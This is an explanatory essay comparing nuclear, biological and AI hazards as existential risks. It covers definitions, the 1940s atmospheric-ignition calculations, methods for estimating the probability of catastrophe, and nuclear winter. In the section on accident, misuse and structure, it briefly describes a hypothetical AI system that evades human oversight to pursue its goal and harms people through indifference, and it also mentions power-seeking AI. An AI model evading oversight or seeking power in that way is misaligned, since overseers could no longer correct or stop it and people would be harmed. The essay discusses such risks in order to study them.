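# Nuclear, biological and AI hazards compared as existential threats

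## What makes a technology an existential threat?

Researchers most often name nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as the technologies that could end humanity. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, and nine countries now have them. Biologists routinely alter viruses and bacteria, but as far as the public record shows, no one has made an organism that could kill most people. An AI system that people could never bring back under control is still only a prediction. Atomic scientists were publishing warnings about the bomb by the end of 1945. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued in a widely read essay that commercial competition was advancing several new technologies faster than anyone could make them safe. Academics have since built a field around studying such dangers. People who seem to disagree about the size of a risk are often talking about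 different outcomes, so the field's terms need careful definition.

### Existential risk, extinction and global catastrophe

Under the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), a risk is existential if it threatens the premature extinction of the intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction has to be premature to count as a catastrophe because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. The clause about potential means that a world dictatorship no one could ever overthrow would also count, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, even if billions of people survived it. Extinction risk is the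 part of existential risk in which nobody survives, or too few people survive for humanity to recover.

Bostrom had earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002), sorted dangers on a grid by scope (personal, local or global) and severity. A harm is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it annihilates or permanently cripples them. A recession in one country is local and endurable, thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. A danger is existential only if it is both global and terminal. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, object that this definition excludes genocide and demotes historical violence on a planetary scale to "catastrophe". The objection has force against anyone who reads the grid as a ranking of evils, but the grid still works as a way of sorting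 harms by reach and permanence, since Bostrom does class genocide as terminal.

"Global catastrophe" has no settled meaning. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum's (2009) review of the book. The Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the death of 10% of the world's population, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025). That is about 820 million of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive, or about eighty times the other threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of humanity on the figures ÓhÉigeartaigh prefers, so it meets the first threshold but falls well short of the second.

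A forecasting tournament shows how much the choice of definition matters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in the various risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, to estimate the probability of disasters by 2100. As Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall to fewer than 5,000 people alive. Alexander doubts that anything in recorded history meets even the definition of catastrophe. By his figures, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades.

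*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist gave catastrophe a 20% chance and extinction 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The groups differ by a factor of about two on catastrophe and six on extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that specialists expected three in ten catastrophes to lead to extinction, and superforecasters one in nine. These ratios are rough, because the medians for the two questions may come from different people, and a slow dying-out would count as extinction without ever passing the five-year test for catastrophe. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, and a single number for "the risk" would hide this.

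### Unintended consequences

None of these definitions mentions intent. People could cause a catastrophe while pursuing some other goal, and the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how this happens in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which lists five causes. People act in ignorance, because the knowledge they would need does not exist or would take too long to gather. They make errors, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They want the immediate result so much that they do not consider later effects, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They hold values that require an act regardless of its consequences. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes and so keep itself from coming true. This last cause is a problem for anyone who forecasts disasters, because a warning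 that people heed will later look like a false alarm.

Merton was writing about consequences that nobody had anticipated. Unintended consequences also include those that people foresaw but did not aim for. Antibiotic resistance is a familiar example. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of it in his Nobel lecture, before the drug was generally on sale (Fleming, 1945). He reported that bacteria became resistant in the laboratory when he exposed them to doses too weak to kill them, and that the same had occasionally happened in patients. He imagined a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat, takes too little and passes the resistant streptococci to his wife, who then dies of pneumonia because the penicillin fails.

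Antibiotic resistance spreads by natural selection. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and the resistant ones multiply, so every course of treatment, needed or not, makes resistance a little more common. Fleming worried about doses that were too small, but researchers now worry at least as much about overuse in medicine and on farms. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (*The Lancet*, 2024) attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance, meaning that those patients would have lived if the same infection had responded to drugs. The count rises to 4.71 million if resistant infections are compared with no infection at all. The corresponding forecasts for 2050 are 1.91 million and 8.22 million. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (PAHO, 2025) reports World Health Organization figures showing that about one in six laboratory-confirmed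 bacterial infections was resistant in 2023, although nearly half of all countries sent in no data.

At the 2021 rate, antibiotic resistance kills 10 million people in about nine years. It is unclear whether this counts as a global catastrophe, because the threshold was meant for events and these deaths accumulate slowly. Of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences, immediacy of interest explains resistance much better than ignorance does, since patients want to be well this week and Fleming had already warned of resistance in 1945.

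### Accident, misuse and structure

The dangers of a technology can be divided into accidents, misuse and structural risks, which come from the incentives around the technology. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that analysts had sorted every danger from AI into the first two categories, and proposed adding the third. Antibiotic resistance also seems to fit neither of the first two, because nobody meant to breed resistant bacteria, yet millions of people knowingly contribute to it every day. Although Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about AI, the division works for nuclear and biological hazards too.

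In an accident, a system behaves in a way that its makers did not intend. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would play almost no part in the reaction. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The best-known biological accident happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant and killed more than 60 people. A small AI accident would be a self-driving car misreading the road. A large one would be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a highly capable system that evades human oversight because it stands in the way of the system's goal, and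 that harms people because it is indifferent to their survival.

Misuse requires a person who intends harm or does not mind causing it. A government that launched an unprovoked nuclear attack would be misusing the weapon, as would terrorists who set off a stolen warhead. The standard biological case is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out nerve-agent attacks. ÓhÉigeartaigh records that the cult wanted to kill everyone on Earth except its own few thousand followers. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention automated phishing and faked video used for political disruption. The same software also makes honest emails and harmless films. Because such "dual use" technology serves both good and bad ends, it is hard to write a ban that covers only the bad ones.

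Structural risk can arise even when nothing malfunctions and nobody intends harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as planned. Similarly, a state that fears losing its nuclear missiles in a surprise attack has reason to fire first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. In biology, defensive research on dangerous germs looks from outside much like preparation for an attack, so two states with purely defensive programmes can each give the other grounds to expand. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who knew that autonomous weapons could fail badly and thought the United States would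 adopt them only if its adversaries did so and gained an edge from their speed. If two governments both hold this view, mutual suspicion is enough for both to start building such weapons.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from other kinds by asking whether the risk would have changed if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer would have prevented an accident, and stopping a terrorist would have prevented an attack, but a structural risk would have stayed about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. By this test antibiotic resistance is also largely structural, because one patient taking the full dose would have had almost no effect on resistance worldwide.

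Real cases can mix technical and organizational causes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also anxious to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death a plain accident, but better software alone would not have removed the pressure on the engineers.

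### Why these three technologies

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, that called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement uses the word "extinction" only for AI. It refers to pandemics in general, although ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. The statement is a claim about priority and does not rank the risks by probability, and many other research leaders think extinction by AI is highly unlikely. There are still reasons to group the three hazards: people create them, a small number of people could set off harm on every continent, and there is no record of the worst case. For natural hazards,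 researchers cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh use the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year, though modern societies may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. The statement does not mention climate change. Several authors consider its direct risk of extinction very low, while others reply that the worst cases remain badly under-studied.

### How to read a probability of catastrophe

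A statement such as "the risk is 5%" means little without the outcome, the period and the conditions. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, whereas forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome over a shorter period. People often make the mistake of comparing these estimates as if they measured the same risk.

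Estimates of extinction risk are hard to compare when their conditions are unstated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large nuclear war has a 20% chance of happening this century and that such a war would have a 5% chance of causing extinction. The overall chance of extinction by this route is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. Two analysts who agree on all these figures may still give different estimates, one quoting the 5% and the other the 1%. For AI, the usual unstated condition is that someone builds a system of a given ability by a given date. Some forecasters also assume that governments will take no new action in response.

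Periods are easier to handle, because arithmetic connects them. If the chance of disaster in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided that p stays the same throughout, and the chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
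|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Multiplying the annual risk p by the number of years n gives a good approximation of the total risk when the risk is small, but overstates it when the risk is larger. At 1% a year, it would make disaster certain within a century, while the exact formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives 63%. The formula can also be used to convert a total risk into an annual one. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the specialists' estimate of a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.08% a year, and the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is about 0.013%.

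Uncertainty about the annual risk, p, also changes the estimated risk over a century. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Those rates give risks of 9.5% and 85% over a century, which average 47%. Averaging the annual rates first gives 1% a year, or 63% over a century. This overstates the danger because, at the higher rate, the disaster has probably happened long before the century ends, so the later years add little risk.

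Most of these risks change from year to year. The chance of nuclear war rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, and many people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to fall in the years when systems first surpass their makers. Each year therefore needs its own probability of catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding one over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding one in each year. An annual risk of 1% for twenty years, followed by 0.1% for eighty, gives a cumulative risk of about 25%, most of it from the first two decades.

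## How can anyone estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened?

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The first people to calculate whether a new technology could destroy the world worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic explosion might start nuclear fusion in the air, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, so if the first reactions heated the surrounding air enough to make it react too, fusion would spread around the planet. Teller discussed the problem with colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division, and they soon became convinced that this could not happen.

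The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1946. The first bomb test had taken place thirteen months earlier, so the report may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. It compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, when they collide fast enough. The fragments of each reaction share their energy with nearby nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. The electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and this radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses through this radiation.

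Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed the worst. They supposed that at high energies every collision close enough for two nuclei to touch would cause a reaction, and they gave each reaction a deliberately high yield. In their calculations, the air still lost energy faster than the reactions produced it at every temperature, though only by a small factor at around 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to near that temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Radiation escaping a fireball that large would also hit fast electrons and carry off still more energy. The physicists nevertheless ended their report by acknowledging a "distant possibility" that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they called further work "highly desirable".

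The three-in-a-million figure that many accounts give as the physicists' estimate of the risk was a limit on how much risk to accept. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces it to a 1959 magazine feature by Pearl S. Buck, who was reporting a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculated chance came out slightly lower. LA-602 contains no probability. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He had been more guarded soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported.

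Bethe gave a separate reason for confidence in an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020. He argued that nuclei in the material around a bomb would react less often than nuclei inside a star, and that even in the sun, protons and carbon react so slowly that it would take several million years to use up the carbon. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that igniting the oceans would require both a bomb of 20 million megatons and seawater with about twenty times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. So Bethe was right about the physics, but it is less clear whether the physicists of 1945 had good reason to be so confident. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because its designers had been extrapolating further from known facts.

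*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the unexpectedly large yield of the Castle Bravo test to show how a careful calculation by experts can fail. The designers counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the lithium-7 as inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons split it too, producing more tritium, and the neglected reaction supplied most of the energy. The designers were Los Alamos physicists who understood the theory and knew that lives depended on the result. Pessimistic assumptions like those in LA-602 guard against errors in a model's numbers, but not against a reaction missing from the model.

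### When the calculation may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turn this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. A safety report gives the probability of X on the assumption that A is true. The probability that people need is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a report calculates the risk of some disaster as one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if there is a flaw is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the report had been flawed. Bethe's "simply impossible" sets P(X | A) to zero, and the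 second term remains.

The correction matters only when the calculated risk is close to 0% or 100%. With the same invented numbers, a calculated risk of 10% would hardly change, but someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should become less sure after allowing for mistakes in the argument.

The chance of a serious flaw in the report is, if anything, higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on the arithmetic. Errors can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The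 prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test used adequate theory but a bad model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

"Probing the Improbable" tests its argument on particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. The analysis had about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times that limit.

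The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument for its safety. The Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed, because nobody on a destroyed planet would be there to notice. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original figure. A flawed argument for safety can still have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a figure for the risk if the argument is flawed, and nobody knows what that figure should be. Ord and colleagues concede this and use 1 in 1,000 in their example only as an illustration. The formula gives good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a billion, but it cannot provide a reliable replacement.

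Independent arguments help more. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, then that a stable one would be dangerous only if it lost its electric charge, which was unlikely, and finally that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails. Together they justify more confidence than a very small number, such as the "less than 10⁻⁴⁰" that one of these physicists mentioned in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The atmospheric case is strong for the same reason, since Bethe's comparison with stars does not depend on the energy balance in LA-602, although both rely on the same nuclear physics.

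### What the record of survival can tell

Physics can be used to determine whether air burns, but it is little help with most other ways humanity might end. For natural hazards, researchers can put an upper limit on the total risk, without listing the hazards, from how long humanity has already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that the rate of natural extinction, μ, has been constant. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), which for small risks is nearly the same as the (1 − p)^n of the previous section. The ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year quoted earlier comes from the genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old. At that risk, the chance of surviving that long would have been e^(−2.3), or one in ten, and at any higher risk it would have been lower.

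The bound depends on which ancestors count and on how much luck one is willing to believe in:

| Record of survival | Risk at which survival is 1-in-10 luck | Risk at which it is 1-in-a-million luck |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
| *Homo sapiens*, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 a year | 1 in 23,000 a year |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 140,000 a year |

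These are upper bounds, and the true risk could be far lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check them against the fossil record of other species. The highest rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That is well below the bounds for *Homo sapiens* but slightly above the bound of 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo*. The genus survived even though whole species such as *Homo erectus* died out, so its bound, the most quoted one, is better evidence about the survival of the human lineage than about that of any one species in it.

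Survivor bias is an obvious objection, since people can only look back on a past in which their ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this matters by modelling a step, such as the origin of language or science, that a species must take before it can study its own past. If the step can happen at any time, the bias weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slow the step usually is. This is because, if extinction were very likely each year, the few species that became observers would mostly have done so early and would be looking back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if observers almost never appear early. The researchers find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

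The bound covers extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. Baum (2023), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that deep human history provides little evidence about the continuing risk of global catastrophe from natural hazards, and that natural pandemics, asteroids and comets, and space weather could all pose large risks. For example, a solar storm could knock out electricity grids, which Stone Age people did not have. Whether this matters depends on how likely a collapse is to be permanent, which the survival record cannot settle because global civilisation is recent.

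The record for human-made hazards is much too short. The world has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, which by the one-in-ten standard rules out an extinction risk above about 2.8% a year. But a risk just below that would still make extinction within a century more than 90% likely. There is no record for AI beyond human control.

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the chance of extinction from the length of human history alone. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) describe the results in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. In one version of the "doomsday argument", the present is a random moment in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth. In that case, humanity's future is less than one thirty-ninth as long as its 200,000-year past, or under about 5,100 years. Another version gives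 a 20% chance of extinction in the next century. The argument uses no evidence about actual hazards, and its result depends on what is counted, so Beard and colleagues see it at most as a way of choosing a starting point before looking at evidence.

### Building a probability from parts

One method is to extrapolate from smaller events. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to estimate how often an impact large enough to darken the sky occurs. Other researchers have extrapolated from past biological attacks and influenza epidemics to much deadlier ones. The method works only if the worst events follow the same statistical curve as the small ones. That is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, but biological hazards change as laboratories improve their safety and airlines carry diseases further than ships did, so estimates based on past events may be too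 high or too low.

Near misses add information when disasters are rare. Suppose asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% a year. Someone who counted only impacts for a century would have a 67% chance of recording none. Counting the asteroids that pass close by gives a much better estimate. Human near misses are harder to interpret because, unlike asteroids, they can depend on someone's judgement. If an officer dismisses a false alarm, that might be evidence that war nearly broke out or that the safeguards work. Analysts who agree on all the facts of such an incident can still disagree about how close it came to war.

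Fault trees are a more systematic way to combine small failures. An engineer starts with the disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it. An "or" gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and an "and" gate joins them when all of them must happen. In an invented example, a warning system has two sensors, each with a 1 in 100 chance of giving a false alarm in a given year. If a launch requires both to be wrong at once, and they fail independently, a simple tree gives 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But if both sensors run the same software, and a bug in it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering both, the risk is about eleven times as high. An analyst who treated the sensors as independent would miss about 90% of that risk.

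Bayesian networks record how the probability of each event depends on the others. Analysts can add new evidence, including near misses, to update every probability in the network. But they have to supply the conditional probabilities themselves, and when evidence is scarce the result depends heavily on their initial guesses. Beard and colleagues knew of no direct application to existential risk when they wrote, though others had used such networks for catastrophic floods.

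The most common method of this type is a simpler one, in which an analyst writes down a chain of events that would lead to disaster, estimates the probability of each event given the ones before it, and multiplies the probabilities. Martin Hellman did this for a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis, and Joe Carlsmith for a catastrophe caused by AI systems that seek power. The chain makes it easy to see where two people disagree, but the probabilities can be extremely uncertain. Beard and colleagues give the example of research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the chance that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier used the same model, and his answer differed from theirs by a factor of more than ten million.

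Multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to a disaster gives the chance of only one route to it. Even if each probability is right, the result understates the total risk when there are other routes. The result will also be wrong if the analyst forgets that each probability must assume the earlier steps have already happened. Someone estimating the chance that a crisis will turn nuclear, for example, has to assume that diplomacy has failed, which makes that chance much higher than it would be on an ordinary day.

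Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that when uncertainty is wide, the average risk of AI catastrophe that forecasters usually quote is misleading. Suppose a disaster needs two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 100%, independently of the other. The four equally likely combinations give risks of 0.01%, 1%, 1% and 100%. The average is about 25%, although the risk is no more than 1% in three of the four cases. The average is still the right number to use for a decision that must be made now, because the decision-maker does not know which case is real. But the spread shows that research to find out could be extremely valuable.

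### Asking people

When researchers lack adequate data and models, they ask for opinions. Of the sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on subjective judgement, including every source on AI. A single expert may be overconfident and may feel bound to defend a published number. Surveys reduce these problems by taking the median of many answers. Independent errors tend to cancel because some are too high and others too low. But experts who read the same papers and go to the same conferences probably share quite a few errors, which taking the median does not remove.

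More structured methods are meant to get better estimates from the same people. In the Delphi technique, experts give estimates anonymously, see how the group answered and why, and then revise. Another approach gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. This has worked in several fields, but nobody can test experts on predicting human extinction, and skill at predicting next year's AI benchmarks may not carry over to it. The 2022 forecasting tournament combined several of these ideas by having specialists and superforecasters try to persuade one another over several months.

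The review rates the main methods on their rigour, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small research group can use them, and how useful their results are for policy.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
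| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting detailed scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These are the informal opinions of three researchers, but it is plausible that the easiest methods to use tend to give the worst results. Those methods are also popular. Beard and colleagues complain that people in the field keep quoting weak estimates when better ones exist. They find no single best method, but recommend wider use of Delphi and similar techniques. Detailed scientific models score well, but researchers need an existing model to adapt, such as one of the climate or asteroid orbits. No comparable model exists for the behaviour of governments or future AI systems.

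### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to deduce the number from a trusted theory, which works for asteroids because they obey known physics, but AI has no such theory. The third is to ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting figures "feelings dressed up as numbers", and note that in a 2022 forecasting tournament the median AI specialist and the median superforecaster differed about eightfold on the risk of extinction by AI.

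Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a good track record, normally a reason to trust a forecaster, does not help with very unlikely events. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose real chance is one in a million. Their forecasts differ only for events that almost never happen, so their scores are nearly identical. With one standard scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident of telling them apart, and with another about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare risks by a factor of 10,000 and still have an excellent record.

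Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have reason to err upwards. Even if all this is true, the risk is not necessarily low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate it, but set those aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict what others may do.

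That last step is a political principle, and the argument relies heavily on it. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently call it small. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay, asking what justified its confident claim that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more general reply. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, someone has to choose using whatever rough probabilities are available.

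Deciding whether to pay for protection also implies a judgment about the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a catastrophe, and that it values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 50,000. A government that understands this and refuses to pay is acting as if the risk were lower than that, or as if the measure would not work, even if it has never written down a number. A written estimate at least lets other people argue with it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, similarly defends probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and as a way of holding forecasters to account for their predictions about AI progress.

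Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of possible risks, including a negligible one. This is sensible where such policies exist, and it requires much less precision than relying on a single estimate. But some precautions are justified only if the risk is substantial. For those, policymakers need to know whether the risk lies above or below the point at which their decision would change. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of a hundred may be good enough if its whole range falls on one side of that point. If the range straddles the point, as it easily could for a burdensome restriction on AI, stating the median more precisely does not help them decide.

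## Could nuclear war end humanity?

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, heat and radiation, but most people live far from any likely target. The main danger to them is famine. If soot from burning cities reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, it would block sunlight around the world. The climate would cool, harvests would fail, and people would starve in countries that had taken no part in the war. Scientists first published this idea, called "nuclear winter", in 1983.

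*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies report requested by Congress, is the latest official review of the evidence. The committee ran no models of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It examined each step from explosion to famine and found the most uncertainty in how cities would burn and how people and economies would respond. Errors accumulate from step to step, so an estimate of deaths is much less certain than an estimate of the cooling that a given amount of soot would cause.

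### How much soot, and how high?

Whether nuclear war could end humanity depends first on how many bombs people would use and where, decisions that nobody can measure in advance. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist. The National Academies suggest modelling exchanges of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single explosion. They also think a country at war would be more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

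The effects of a nuclear blast are well understood. As James Scouras of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory explains in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019), the United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and its military mostly wanted to know whether its weapons would destroy Soviet targets. Fire was harder to predict and received less attention. The heat of an explosion can ignite material kilometres away, and the blast wave that follows starts more fires but also blows some out. Researchers know little about how collapsed buildings burn, and they have better data on the fuel in forests than in cities. Past city fires may be a poor guide because builders now use different materials.

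The height of the smoke matters as much as the amount. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes soot within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, soot can stay for years, and it rises further because the black particles absorb sunlight and warm the air around them. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 confirmed this. Their smoke contained between 6,000 and 20,000 tonnes of soot, and sunlight lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it circled the world for months. But even the smallest war in the famine studies involves at least 250 times as much soot, which would have to come from burning cities.

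The main dispute concerns a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Researchers at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research concluded that about 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere and cool the planet. Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fireballs, the fires and the global climate in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), and found no nuclear winter. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres and soon left the atmosphere. Significant effects on global temperature lasted no more than five years and were much smaller than in the earlier studies.

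The Los Alamos team also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the air at 9 to 13 kilometres, and got roughly the same cooling as the earlier work. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about the climate response but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), which compares their results, reaches the same conclusion.

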